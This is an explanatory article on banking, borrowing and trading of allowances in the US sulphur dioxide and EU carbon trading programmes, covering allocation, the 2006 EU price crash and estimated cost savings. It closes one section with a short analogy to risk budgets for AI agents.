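# Banking, borrowing and trading of allowances in emissions cap-and-trade, and what they imply for AI risk budgets

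## What a tradable cap is, and the three kinds of flexibility

Cap-and-trade limits pollution by setting a cap, which is the total amount that a group of polluters may emit over some period, usually a year. The government creates permits, called allowances, that add up to the cap. Each allowance covers one unit of emissions, and polluters can buy and sell them. A power company with 1,000 one-ton allowances may emit 1,000 tons, and to emit more it has to buy allowances from someone else.

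Before 1990, American air regulators mostly set one emission limit for a whole class of plants or prescribed the equipment that every plant had to install, an approach that came to be called "command-and-control". Chan, Stavins and colleagues (2012) explain in *The SO2 Allowance-Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990* that plants differ in age, technology and fuel, so a rule that costs one owner little may cost another a great deal. The cost of cutting one more unit of emissions is called the marginal abatement cost. If it is $100 at one plant and $300 at another, the same reduction costs less at the first plant. Under cap-and-trade, the regulator doesn't need to know which plant is which, because owners can compare their own costs with the price of an allowance.

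Much of the evidence on tradable caps comes from the US Acid Rain Program, which limits sulphur dioxide from power plants, and the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), which limits carbon dioxide and some other greenhouse gases. The two programmes follow similar yearly routines.

### The yearly cycle

Congress wrote the American cap on sulfur dioxide into law, in the U.S. Code section *Sulfur dioxide allowance program for existing and new units*. From 2000 on, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may not issue allowances for more than 8.90 million tons a year, apart from some listed exceptions. If the allocation formulas add up to more than that, EPA must reduce the plants' basic shares in proportion.

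Next the regulator issues the allowances, free or at auction. American utilities received nearly all of theirs free, under formulas based on the fuel their plants had burned in 1985–87. According to EPA (2026), 2.8 percent go instead to a yearly auction open to anyone, including brokers and environmental groups. In the U.S. Code's title *The Public Health and Welfare*, Congress defined an allowance as an authorisation to emit one ton of sulphur dioxide "during or after a specified calendar year". That year is the allowance's vintage. A 2023 allowance can cover a ton emitted in 2023 or any later year, but not one emitted earlier. Allowances can go on sale years before anyone may use them. At EPA's *2023 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2023), bidders could buy allowances first usable in 2023 or in 2030. Congress also declared that an allowance is not a property right, so the government may limit or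 end it.

Someone must then measure the emissions, because operators need allowances only for the tons that are recorded. EPA's *Acid Rain Program Annual Reconciliation Fact Sheet* explains that most generating units in the American program have continuous monitors, and that their operators send the data every quarter to EPA, which checks them for gaps and errors. European operators follow a monitoring plan that the authorities approve beforehand. They write a yearly report, have an accredited verifier check it, and submit it by 31 March of the following year, according to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*.

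A registry records who holds which allowances. The EU's is an online database of accounts, which the European Commission likens to a bank's record of its customers and their money. It also lists each operator's verified emissions, so that they can be compared with its allowances at the end of the year. In the United States, the parties to a sale need no permission to make the deal, but it takes effect only when EPA has received and recorded a certificate signed by both.

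After the year ends, each polluter surrenders, or hands back, allowances to cover what it emitted. American utilities have until 1 March, which gives them 60 days to buy any they lack. EPA then moves one allowance per ton into a retirement account, where nobody can use it again. European operators surrender theirs by 30 September. The European Union's original rules, *Directive 2003/87/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2003), set the deadline at 30 April.

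The last step is the penalty for a shortfall. Congress set it at $2,000 per excess ton in 1990, and adjustments for inflation had raised it to $3,152 by 2006. The EU charged €40 per tonne in the first three years of its trading system and €100 after that, now also adjusted for inflation, and it publishes the offenders' names. If a fine were the only penalty, a plant could pay it and go on emitting, and the cap would only put a price on the excess. Both systems therefore also make the offender hand over the missing allowances, normally in the following year, which reduces later supply.

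Compliance has been very good. EPA's *Progress Report* (2023) shows that every facility in the Acid Rain Program held enough allowances for 2022, though this is a weak test because allowances cleared at 4 cents each in the 2023 auction. *Lessons Learned from SO2 Allowance Trading* (Stavins, 2005) provides better evidence. It reported very high compliance when cutting emissions was still costly, and attributed this to a fine more than ten times the marginal abatement cost.

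### Trading, banking and borrowing

A polluter can emit more or less than its yearly allocation in three ways. Trading means buying allowances from other holders or selling to them. Banking means saving unused allowances to cover emissions in a later period, and the total that all holders have saved is called the bank. Borrowing means covering present emissions with allowances from a later period.

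In this example, two power plants, A and B, would each emit 100 tons a year without cuts, and each receives 60 allowances a year for two years. The table gives the tons they emit under four sets of rules, each allowing at most one kind of flexibility.

| Rule | A, year 1 | A, year 2 | B, year 1 | B, year 2 | Both, year 1 | Both, year 2 | Two-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flexibility | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 | 120 | 240 |
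| Trading | 30 | 30 | 90 | 90 | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| Banking | 40 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 100 | 140 | 240 |
| Borrowing | 60 | 60 | 80 | 40 | 140 | 100 | 240 |

In the trading row, A can cut a ton for $100 and B for $300. A cuts 30 tons more than it must each year and sells the spare allowances to B. Any price between $100 and $300 leaves both better off. Total emissions each year stay the same, but A emits less and B emits more, which may matter a good deal to the people living near B.

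In the banking row, A expects cuts to cost more in the second year, perhaps because cheap low-sulphur coal is running out. It cuts 20 extra tons in the first year and uses the 20 saved allowances in the second. Each plant's two-year total stays at 120 tons, but second-year emissions exceed the yearly cap. In the borrowing row, B's new equipment won't be ready until the second year, so B uses 20 of that year's allowances early and must then keep within the remaining 40.

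A programme can allow some of these and forbid others. The Acid Rain Program permits trading and unlimited banking but bans borrowing. A utility may sell a future allowance before EPA has issued it, but the buyer can't use it before its year. The European rules on banking have changed. Under the 2003 Directive, an allowance was valid only for the trading period in which it was issued. The first period lasted three years and later ones five. Governments could choose whether to replace leftover allowances with new ones at the end of the first period, but had to do so after later periods. In the end, holders could not carry first-period allowances into the second. Allowances issued from 2013 onwards never expire, and those issued for 2021–2030 cover only emissions from 2021 or later.

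### A limit per year and a limit on the total

Banking changes what the cap limits. The arithmetic is that of a savings account:

bank at year's end = bank at year's start + allowances issued − emissions

Without banking or borrowing, leftover allowances expire, and each year's emissions must stay at or below that year's issue. With banking, the only requirement is that the bank never falls below zero, which means that total emissions since the start can never exceed total allowances issued. In any one year, emissions can be as high as that year's issue plus everything in the bank. If the programme also permits borrowing, the balance can temporarily fall below zero, and the limit on total emissions holds only if borrowers return the allowances they owe.

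During the Acid Rain Program's first five years, the plants emitted far less than their allowances permitted. *US SO2 Emissions Trading*, a case study by the consultancy Ricardo Energy & Environment, puts the bank of saved allowances at the end of that phase at 11.6 million, or about 1.3 times a full year's issue under the limit that followed. Over the next few years, utilities drew on this bank and emitted more than the yearly cap. This was legal because Congress had told EPA not to count saved allowances when applying the 8.90-million-ton limit. That limit restricts how many allowances EPA issues each year, and so limits emissions only over the long run.

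Whether this is a loss depends on how the pollutant causes harm. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere and stays there for a very long time, so a ton emitted this year and a ton emitted three years from now do nearly the same harm, and it makes sense to limit the total. Sulphur dioxide harms people soon after it leaves the stack, so a year of heavy emissions does more harm to the people who breathe them that year, even if earlier emissions were low.

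### The US Acid Rain Program

By the late 1980s, people were increasingly concerned that acid rain was damaging lakes, forests and buildings in the northeastern United States and southeastern Canada. Its main ingredient was sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power plants. In Title IV of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, Congress aimed to cut annual national emissions of the gas by 10 million tons from their 1980 level, which Chan and colleagues put at about 25.9 million tons. They describe the result as the world's first large-scale use of cap-and-trade to control pollution.

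Phase I of the programme ran from 1995 to 1999 and covered the 263 generating units (single boilers or turbines) with the heaviest emissions. According to Stavins, these belonged to 110 power plants and 61 utilities. Almost all the units were east of the Mississippi. Phase II began in 2000 and covered about 3,200 units, nearly every coal-fired plant in the continental United States. Chan and colleagues give the Phase II cap as 8.95 million tons a year, slightly above the statute's basic figure and roughly half of what the power sector emitted in 1980.

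The largest benefit was to public health, which Congress had not been aiming at. Cutting sulphur dioxide reduced the fine particles in the air, and Chan and colleagues put the resulting health gains on the order of $50 billion a year by 2010, against programme costs of about half a billion. They note that estimates of the benefits vary widely.

The programme still exists. EPA's *Progress Report* (2024) counts 3,236 units at 1,135 power plants in 2023, and the agency scheduled its 34th annual auction for 31 March 2026. Hardly anyone needs the allowances any more, and the 2024 auction raised $5,000 in total (EPA 2024).

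### The EU Emissions Trading System

The European system grew out of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that gave 37 industrialised countries binding limits on greenhouse gases. EU lawmakers adopted the directive establishing the system in 2003, and trading began in 2005. One European allowance covers one tonne of carbon dioxide, or an amount of another greenhouse gas with the same warming effect.

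The European Commission's history of the system describes a series of trading periods, each with its own rules. The first, from 2005 to 2007, was a pilot covering carbon dioxide from power generators and energy-intensive industry. Each national government set its own cap and gave away almost all the allowances. The caps were too loose, and by 2007 the price had fallen to zero. The second period, from 2008 to 2012, coincided with the first round of Kyoto targets. Governments now had verified emissions data and set a lower cap, but the 2008 economic crisis cut emissions more than expected and left a large surplus of allowances. In the third, from 2013 to 2020, a single EU-wide cap replaced the national ones and auctions became the normal way of issuing allowances.

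The fourth period runs from 2021 to 2030. The cap falls linearly each year, currently by 4.3 percent and from 2028 by 4.4 percent. At that rate, the cap would reach zero around 2040, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026). In July 2026 the Commission proposed slower cuts of 3.7 percent a year from 2031 and 1.7 percent from 2036. It also reports that the sectors in the system have cut their emissions by more than half since 2005, but this figure includes reductions caused by the recession as well as those caused by the cap.

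### AI risk budgets

An AI risk budget is a cap on the summed risk of harm that one or more artificial intelligence systems may take on over a period. The argument for one is that small risks can add up even when each action is checked. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, such as running software or placing orders, can take thousands of actions in a short time. Suppose a checker could estimate each action's chance of causing serious harm, which is far harder than metering a smokestack, and approved any action with a chance of 1 in 10,000 or less. Every action might pass, but after 5,000 independent actions at that limit, the chance that at least one had caused serious harm would be about 39 percent. Some authors therefore propose limiting the sum, with each action counting against the budget. The designer of such a budget faces the same three choices as the designer of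 an emissions market: whether one agent may transfer its unused share to another, whether an agent may save what it hasn't used, and whether it may draw now on a later period's budget.

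## Setting the cap and handing out allowances: the EU's first trading period

Before an emissions market opens, a regulator has to decide how many allowances to issue in total and how many each emitter gets. Both decisions depend on estimates of emissions, and emitters usually know more about their own emissions than the regulator does. In the EU's first trading period, from 2005 to 2007, governments relied heavily on figures from the companies they were about to regulate and issued more allowances than those companies turned out to need.

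### Measured or projected emissions

A regulator can set a cap by taking the plants' measured emissions from some past years and subtracting a cut. Or it can project what the plants would emit in the coming years without the system, which economists call business-as-usual emissions, and subtract the cut from that. A projection can allow for economic growth and planned closures. But nobody can observe what emissions would have been without the system, so an error in the projection is hard to prove even afterwards, and any error carries over into the cap. If true business-as-usual emissions are 100 million tonnes and the projection is 105 million, a cap 2 percent below the projection allows 102.9 million tonnes and requires no cuts.

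Over-allocation means issuing more allowances than emitters would have needed if they had made no cuts. Ellerman and Buchner (2006), in *Over-Allocation or Abatement?*, recommend using the term only in this sense. Critics of the EU system often used it for any cap they thought too weak.

### Grandfathering, benchmarking and auctions

Grandfathering gives each plant free allowances in proportion to its past emissions. Benchmarking also gives allowances away, but calculates each plant's share by multiplying its output by a standard emission rate, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of cement, so a dirty plant gets no more than a clean one with the same output. In an auction, plants buy the allowances they want.

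A hypothetical company runs a cement works that emits 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and makes 125,000 tonnes of cement a year. The company privately expects the works to emit 104,000 tonnes, and allowances cost €20 each. The table shows how much the company would gain each year by overstating one figure by 5 percent.

| Basis of allocation | Figure overstated | Allowances if honest | Allowances if overstated | Yearly gain |
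|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past emissions | Emissions record | 100,000 | 105,000 | €100,000 |
| Projected emissions | Forecast | 104,000 | 109,200 | €104,000 |
| Benchmark of 0.7 tonnes per tonne of cement | Output | 87,500 | 91,875 | €87,500 |
| Auction | Any | 0 | 0 | €0 |

The first three offer similar gains but different risks of getting caught. An inspector can check past emissions against fuel bills, and output against sales. A forecast that proves too high is harder to challenge, because the company can reply that demand was weak or that it worked hard to cut emissions.

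Such claims loosen the cap if the regulator adds them up and adopts the sum as the cap, because all the companies can then gain at once by inflating their figures. If the regulator instead fixes the cap before sharing it out, a company that inflates its figure takes allowances from its rivals, who have reason to object, and nobody gains if all of them inflate by 5 percent.

A company can also inflate its baseline by actually emitting more. If it learns that its 2005 emissions will determine its yearly allocation for 2008–2012, an extra tonne in 2005 uses up one allowance and earns it one more in each of those five years. Grubb and Neuhoff (2006), in *Allocation and Competitiveness in the EU Emissions Trading Scheme*, warned of this when some proposed 2005 as the base year. In their ranking of allocation methods, auctions cause no such distortion. A benchmark based on a plant's capacity encourages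 owners to keep old plants open, and one that differs by fuel also favours the dirtier fuel. Repeatedly updating allocations from recent emissions has all these effects and also reduces the incentive to invest in energy efficiency.

Nearly every government chose grandfathering. Ellerman and Joskow (2008), in *The European Union's Emissions Trading System in perspective*, explain that benchmarks were rare because factories in the same industry make different things in different ways, and no ready-made standard existed. Governments could auction up to 5 percent of their allowances, but only Denmark auctioned the full share, and auctions accounted for 0.13 percent of the European total. The EU moved to common benchmarks for free allowances in 2013, and Sartor, Lecourt and Palliere, in *Free allocations in EU ETS Phase 3*, found that these favoured cleaner installations.

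Grubb and Neuhoff valued each year's allowances at €22–66 billion, assuming prices between €10 and €30. Free allowances won the consent of industries that might otherwise have fought the system for years, but they also produced large profits. A power company that uses an allowance gives up the chance to sell it, so it treats the market price as a cost even if it paid nothing. Jos Sijm and colleagues, cited by Ellerman and Joskow, estimated that generators in four countries passed 40 to 70 percent of this cost on in wholesale electricity prices in early 2005. Because a company can sell the allowances it doesn't use, one with free allowances still saves money by cutting emissions, as long as allowances have a price.

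### The national plans

EU lawmakers left governments little time. The directive became law in October 2003, national allocation plans were due at the end of March 2004, and trading was to start in January 2005. In its plan, each government proposed a national total of allowances and a share for every installation (a power station or factory in the system). The European cap was the sum of the national totals. Ellerman and Joskow report that only five governments submitted their plans on time, and that the Commission approved the last plan, from Greece, six months after trading had begun.

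Governments lacked good emissions data for their plans. They had estimates of national emissions, but the system covered only installations responsible for 30 to 70 percent of each country's total, and before 2005 nobody had a reason to collect data for exactly those installations. According to Ellerman and Buchner, companies supplied their own past emissions, largely voluntarily and with little time for verification, knowing that their allowances would depend on the figures. Officials cross-checked the figures where they had other records, and companies could be expected to watch for exaggeration by competitors. Still, a company unsure of a figure had good reason to pick the higher one. The base periods also varied from two to six years, and British rules allowed some low observations to be dropped from the average. In eastern Europe, past data were poor and industry was changing quickly,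 so governments there relied more on projections.

The Commission advised that a national cap should not exceed projected emissions or endanger the country's Kyoto target, and it removed 290 million allowances from the plans over the three years. The remaining allowances were expected to require a cut in emissions of only 1 or 2 percent across the EU.

### The crash of April 2006

Analysts had expected a price of €8 to €12, and trading began at about €8, but by the summer of 2005 an allowance cost more than €20. Observers pointed to a cold late winter, a dry summer in southern Europe and expensive natural gas, which made power companies burn more coal. These explanations were reasonable, but Ellerman and Joskow add another that became clear only later. Most of the companies that needed allowances were western European power generators, which were buying, while most of those with allowances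 to spare were industrial firms or eastern European companies, which had no obligation to sell. Many in the east couldn't deliver allowances anyway because their national registries had not opened, and Poland's opened only in mid-2006.

The price of an EU allowance fell from €29.20 on Monday 24 April 2006 to €13.35 at that Friday's close, as governments reported their 2005 emissions. The previous Friday, the newsletter *Carbon Market Europe* had carried a guest editorial headed "CO2 price still too low". On Tuesday 25 April the Netherlands and the Czech Republic announced that their installations had emitted 7 and 15 percent less than their allowances permitted, and the price fell by about a tenth. France and the Walloon region of Belgium then reported surpluses too, and Spain reported a smaller shortage than traders had expected. IEMA (2006), a British professional body for environmental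 managers, gave the low point as €11.5 on 2 May, down from €30 on 24 April.

The Commission published the full data on 15 May. Using later updates to the data, Ellerman and Buchner counted 2,088 million allowances for 2005 against 2,007 million tonnes of emissions, a surplus of 81 million, or 3.9 percent. The price settled at around €15 until September, then fell to almost zero by March 2007, while allowances for the second period, 2008–2012, stayed near €20.

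### Over-allocation or real cuts?

Many people took the surplus as proof that governments had issued too much. It is not proof, because a company that cuts emissions in order to sell or save allowances also ends the year with some left over. In symbols:

surplus = (allowances issued − business-as-usual emissions) + emissions cut

If the part in brackets is positive, there was over-allocation. A surplus of 3 percent could come from a cap 3 percent above business-as-usual emissions with no cuts, or from a cap 2 percent below them with cuts of 5 percent.

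Ellerman and Buchner approached the problem from both ends. For over-allocation they looked at how surpluses and shortages were spread among a country's installations. Under a reasonably tight cap, some plants should have too few allowances, because they grew or because cutting was expensive for them. If almost none do, the cap was probably too loose. For a country with an overall surplus, they divided that surplus by the sum of the surpluses at all installations that had one. For a country with an overall shortage, they divided it by the sum of the individual shortages and put a minus sign in front. The result, which they call the net ratio, runs from −1 to +1. These are some of the 2005 figures, in millions of tonnes or allowances, with ratios calculated from their data:

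| Country | Allowances | Emissions | Surpluses at installations | Shortages at installations | Net ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 13.5 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 0.01 | +1.00 |
| Czech Republic | 96.9 | 82.5 | 14.6 | 0.2 | +0.99 |
| France | 150.4 | 131.3 | 23.4 | 4.2 | +0.82 |
| Germany | 495.0 | 474.0 | 46.2 | 25.3 | +0.45 |
| Spain | 172.1 | 182.9 | 24.1 | 34.8 | −0.31 |
| United Kingdom | 206.0 | 242.5 | 14.5 | 50.9 | −0.72 |

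In Lithuania, only three of 100 installations were short of allowances, and the country as a whole had about twice as many as it needed. Ellerman and Buchner suggested that a value above +0.6 was reason to suspect over-allocation. Countries with 71 percent of all allowances were below that threshold. The countries above it had a combined surplus of about 100 million allowances, which Ellerman and Buchner treated as an upper estimate of over-allocation in 2005.

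The ratio can be misleading. Denmark and Finland both scored above +0.95, but 2005 was a wet year in Scandinavia, and hydroelectric power replaced much of the electricity from coal plants. Denmark had also issued 40 percent of its three-year total of allowances that year. *The EU Emissions Trading Scheme in numbers* (Graichen and Graichen, 2007) reports that the same countries' power plants ran short of allowances in the dry year that followed.

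Differences between industries were just as large. Graichen and Graichen found average surpluses over 2005 and 2006 of 18 percent in iron and steel, 18 percent in ceramics and 19 percent in paper, but an average shortage of 0.4 percent at combustion plants, which are mostly power stations. Many western European governments had assigned the whole expected shortage to power companies, which could switch from coal to gas and had no competitors outside Europe. Industry's surplus was therefore partly a deliberate favour and partly the result of poor forecasting.

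Ellerman and Buchner estimated real cuts by taking the baseline emissions used in the national plans, centred roughly on 2002, and adjusting them for each country's economic growth and recent trend in carbon dioxide per unit of output. This gave business-as-usual emissions of 2,150 million tonnes for 2005, about 144 million above what the installations emitted. Exaggerated baselines would inflate that difference, so the two calculated how much exaggeration would eliminate the estimated cuts, and found it was 5 percent in the older member states and 12 percent in eight eastern European ones. They thought both figures unlikely, but they suspected that the eastern baselines were exaggerated, because these implied that companies there had cut emissions by more than twice the percentage that western companies had, while barely able to trade. They concluded that cuts were probably between 50 and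 200 million tonnes. Even 50 million would account for more than half of the surplus.

*Over-allocation or abatement?* (Ellerman and Buchner, 2008) used a second year of data and put emissions about 3 percent below allocations over 2005 and 2006. It narrowed the pair's estimate of emissions cuts to between 50 and 100 million tonnes a year. Erik Delarue and colleagues simulated the European power system, in work that Ellerman and Joskow consider more rigorous, and estimated cuts of 88 million tonnes in 2005 and 59 million in 2006 for electricity alone.

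The split between over-allocation and real cuts remains very uncertain. *Abatement and allocation in the pilot phase of the EU ETS* (Anderson and Di Maria, 2011) estimated over-allocation of about 280 million allowances and cuts of 247 million tonnes over the three years. It also found 73 million tonnes of "emissions inflation", meaning emissions above business as usual, possibly because companies were unsure how later rules would treat them. That leaves a net reduction of 174 million tonnes. An earlier version of the study, *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS* by Di Maria, Anderson and Convery, put cuts at 107 million tonnes and inflation at 119 million, which would mean the system slightly raised emissions. Both versions found substantial over-allocation and some real cuts, but little else is certain. The picture looks clearer for Lithuania, where a later study cited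 by the OECD found no significant effect on emissions.

### Why the price went to zero

A surplus of only a few percent was enough to make first-period allowances worthless because they expired. Companies could move them freely between 2005, 2006 and 2007, but 23 of the 25 governments barred their use from 2008 on, and the other two, France and Poland, later did the same.

The bar left only two possible endings. If allowances exceeded emissions over the three years, the leftover ones would be waste paper. If emissions exceeded allowances, some company would be short, and it would have to pay the €40 fine and still surrender a second-period allowance. The price before the end should therefore be roughly

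first-period price = probability of a shortage × (€40 + second-period price)

Alberola and Chevallier (2007), in *European Carbon Prices and Banking Restrictions*, use this relation, taken from Ellerman and John Parsons, to estimate the probability of a shortage from the two prices. Just before the crash both prices were around €30, which implies a 43 percent chance of a shortage. Afterwards the first-period price was about €15 and the second-period price about €20, which implies 25 percent. By March 2007 traders were sure of a surplus and the first-period price was zero. The second-period price held because it depended on a new, tighter cap. If holders had been free to carry allowances over, anyone could have bought first-period allowances for a few cents in 2007 and used them in 2008 instead of €20 ones, which would have pulled the two prices together.

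Alberola and Chevallier also tested the effect of the bar statistically. Under Hotelling's rule, the price of an asset that costs nothing to store and stays useful should rise at about the rate of interest. They compared daily price changes from July 2005 to May 2007 with the interest rate, the implied probability of a shortage and the dates of official exchanges between the Commission and France or Poland about the second-period plans. Prices did not follow Hotelling's rule before or after the crash. After the crash, the shortage probability and the French exchanges had statistically significant effects, but the Polish exchanges did not. They concluded that the bar had helped push prices down.

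This is weaker evidence than it looks. The shortage probability is calculated using the first-period price, so it necessarily moves with the price it is supposed to explain. The French effect is positive, which suggests that prices rose, or fell less, around those announcements. The gap between the two price series is much more convincing. In early 2007, an allowance to emit a tonne that year was nearly free, while an allowance to emit a tonne in 2008 cost about €20.

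### The case for the bar

Ellerman and Joskow call the bar on carrying allowances into the second period a major design flaw, but they find the reason for it understandable. From 2008 every country in the system except Malta and Cyprus had a binding Kyoto target. In those countries, each allowance carried over would have let a power station or factory emit more, and the government would have had to cut emissions by the same amount in transport or housing, or buy credits abroad. Grubb and Neuhoff, writing weeks after the crash, warned that carrying the surplus forward without fixing its cause could spoil the second period too.

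By Ellerman and Joskow's figures, the surplus for 2005 and 2006 was about 328 million allowances, including those that governments still held in reserve. The second-period cap for the same 25 countries was 132 million tonnes a year below 2005 emissions, or about 660 million tonnes over five years. Carrying over just those two years' surplus could have cancelled about half of that reduction.

Governments could also set new caps using better data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2006)725* (2006) explains that the Commission checked the proposed national caps by multiplying verified 2005 emissions by expected growth and by the expected fall in carbon intensity, then adding any newly covered plants. Graichen and Graichen report that, on this basis, the Commission cut the proposed caps by 10.5 percent on average. Basing a national cap on 2005 emissions need not reward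 a plant for polluting, provided the government divides the cap among plants on some other basis.

This fresh start hurt companies that had really cut emissions. Their saved allowances became worthless, along with those of companies that had simply received too many, and for most of 2007 nobody had a financial reason to cut further. Alberola and Chevallier describe this as a possible sacrifice of the first period for the sake of the second. The Commission would accept carried-over allowances if the government deducted them from its next cap. That would have kept the total the same, but over-supplied companies would have kept their windfall while everyone receiving new allowances got fewer. Since little was known about which companies had earned their surplus, letting it all expire was probably the better choice. But this works only once, because companies that expect every surplus to expire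 have no reason to make early cuts.

### Warning signs

A designer could have foreseen much of this in 2004. The planned cut was 1 or 2 percent, while Ellerman and Joskow estimate that weather, economic growth and other factors can move business-as-usual emissions by 5 to 10 percent. A surplus was therefore quite likely even with unbiased baselines, and because allowances expired at the end of 2007, a surplus would push their price to zero. The companies supplying the baselines also stood to gain from high ones. Once trading began, the high price was poor evidence that the cap was tight, because so many potential sellers were absent from the market. Since operators reported only once a year, almost half of the period had passed before anyone could compare total emissions with the cap.

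The Acid Rain Program also began with a wrong forecast. Analysts had expected sulphur dioxide allowances to cost about $250, but they started at about $130 and fell to $70 by early 1996, after the first quarterly emissions data came out. However, the program's cap required cuts of more than half from historical emissions, so a forecasting error of a few percent could not make it meaningless. Utilities could also save unused allowances for the stricter years after 2000.

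Its allocations were also much harder to inflate. Congress based them on fuel burned in 1985–87, which utilities could no longer change when the law passed in 1990. Utilities could still lobby for special treatment, and Congress did write in extra allowances for plants in certain states. But Congress also fixed the total, so larger basic shares could not have loosened the cap.

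## Trading between emitters: what it saves and where it moves the harm

A plant owner who can buy and sell allowances has to decide how much to cut. Suppose a plant would emit u tons a year without any cuts and holds A allowances. It cuts q tons at a cost of C(q), and an allowance costs p. Over the year it spends

total cost = C(q) + p × (u − q − A)

The second term is the plant's bill for extra allowances, or its income if it has some to sell. Cutting one more ton raises the first term by the marginal abatement cost and lowers the second by p, so the plant keeps cutting until its marginal abatement cost equals p. Every other plant faces the same price, so they all end up with the same marginal abatement cost.

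This is also the cheapest way to meet the cap, because whenever marginal costs differ, shifting a ton of cuts to the cheaper plant saves money. Muller and Mendelsohn (2007), in *Efficient Pollution Regulations*, derive the same condition from the regulator's problem of minimising everyone's combined costs under a fixed cap. As long as the number of free allowances, A, doesn't depend on current emissions, it affects who pays but not how much the plant cuts.

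If two plants each emit 100 tons and hold 70 allowances, together they must cut 60 tons. Cutting q tons costs plant A q² dollars and plant B 2q² dollars, so their marginal costs are 2q and 4q. If each cuts 30 tons, A spends $900 and B $1,800, or $2,700 in all. But A could cut another ton for about $60, and B would save about $120 by cutting one less, so they trade until A cuts 40 tons and B cuts 20. Both marginal costs then equal the allowance price of $80. The cuts now cost A $1,600 and B $800, or $2,400 in all. B pays A $800 for ten allowances, so A ends up $100 better off than under equal cuts, and B $200.

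More generally, if the marginal costs are aq and bq and the alternative is for each plant to cut K tons, trading saves

saving = K² × (a − b)² ÷ (2 × (a + b))

If the plants have the same costs, trading saves nothing. If each has to cut only half as much, the saving falls to a quarter of what it was. Both effects help explain why estimates of the savings from real markets differ so much.

### What trading saved in the Acid Rain Program

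An economist estimating the savings from trading has to choose another rule that Congress might have passed and work out what it would have cost. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) reports savings of 15 to 90 percent across studies that used different alternatives and different years.

Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues (2000), in *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities*, used two alternatives. Under forced scrubbing, utilities would have had to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the flue gas. Under a uniform standard, every plant could have emitted the same amount per unit of heat from its fuel, by any method it liked, but without trading. They estimated marginal abatement costs from 1985–94 data on 734 generating units that could switch between high- and low-sulphur coal, and then calculated the cheapest way to reach a given national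 total. These are their yearly costs, in millions of 1995 dollars:

| | 1995 | 1996 | 2010 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced scrubbing | – | – | 2,600 |
| Uniform standard | 802 | 777 | 1,820 |
| Trading at the lowest possible cost | 552 | 571 | 1,040 |
| What utilities actually spent (estimate) | 832 | 910 | – |

Trading could have saved $250 million in 1995 and $206 million in 1996. On these estimates it saved nothing, because utilities spent more than they would have under a uniform standard. The 1995 result is shaky, though. A survey of the industry by Denny Ellerman and colleagues put actual spending that year at $728 million, which would turn a $30 million loss into a $74 million gain. In the model, plants can also change their equipment and coal contracts immediately, which makes real utilities look wasteful in the first years.

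Carlson and colleagues projected that trading would save $784 million in 2010, or 43 percent of the cost of a uniform standard. Ellerman and colleagues expected far more, $1.92 billion a year in Phase II, and in 1994 the General Accounting Office, which audits spending for Congress, had estimated $3.1 billion a year.

Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits of the Acid Rain Program*, studied what plants did in 2002, before EPA's plans for tighter limits changed the market. Their model covered 761 older coal-fired units. For each unit, the owner had 36 options for where to buy coal and could choose whether to install a scrubber. They used the owners' actual choices to estimate how much weight owners gave to the price of coal, the cost of a scrubber, the cost of converting a boiler and the price of allowances. They then removed the allowance price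 from the model and imposed a uniform standard that gave the same total emissions, about 7.1 million tons. Trading cost $186–200 million less than the standard, a saving of about 20 percent. Muller and Mendelsohn cite a similar estimate, $150 million a year, from Nathaniel Keohane.

That is only about a quarter of what Carlson and colleagues had projected. One reason is that the 761 units emitted 40 percent more in 2002 than their allowances for that year, and covered the rest with purchased and saved ones. A uniform standard that allowed the same total would therefore have been fairly loose, leaving little for trading to save. Carlson and colleagues had modelled the much tighter limit that would apply once the bank was gone. Also, 14 of the units installed scrubbers after 1995, which Carlson and colleagues had assumed nobody would do. These scrubbers cost $247 to $1,702 per ton removed,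 when an allowance cost about $160, and added about $88 million to the industry's costs in 2002.

Chan, Chupp and colleagues call their estimated saving of $200 million a lower bound, because it leaves out the benefits of banking and of any inventions that trading encouraged. But they also assumed that, under a uniform standard, utilities could not have shifted output from their dirtiest plants to cleaner ones. They acknowledge that this assumption probably overstates the saving, so the figure is better read as a rough estimate than as a minimum.

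### Cheap coal and cautious utilities

In 1997 EPA's administrator, Carol Browner, pointed out that industry had once predicted allowance prices of $1,500 a ton, and that allowances were selling for less than $100. Cheaper rail freight accounted for much of this difference, although many people took it as the measure of what trading had achieved. A federal commission had set freight rates until laws passed in 1976 and 1980 let railways set their own. It then became much cheaper to carry coal that was low in sulphur and cheap to mine from the Powder River Basin in Wyoming and Montana to power stations further east. Carlson and colleagues calculated that between 1985 and 1995 cheaper fuel lowered the marginal abatement cost at a typical Phase I unit by about $200 a ton, and better technology by about $50.

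Plants under a uniform standard could have bought the same coal, so this part of the fall is not a saving from trading. It is a saving from flexibility when compared with forced scrubbing, because a plant that has to run a scrubber anyway gains little from cleaner coal. Chan, Stavins and colleagues make this point in the programme's defence, and report that 52 percent of Phase I units switched or blended coals, while only 10 percent installed scrubbers. In the projections for 2010, trading costs $1.6 billion a year less than forced scrubbing. About half of that saving comes from letting each plant choose its own method, which a uniform standard would also allow, and half from trading between plants.

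Carlson and colleagues argue that cheap coal also reduced the gains from trade, because lower freight charges made costs more alike across the country. Their projections barely show this effect, though it makes sense in theory. With 1989 coal prices and technology, a uniform standard would cost $2.67 billion in 2010 and trading $1.90 billion, a difference of $770 million, almost the same as in their main estimate. The 1989 version also used an older way of estimating emissions that made the cap about 7 percent looser, which may hide some of the effect.

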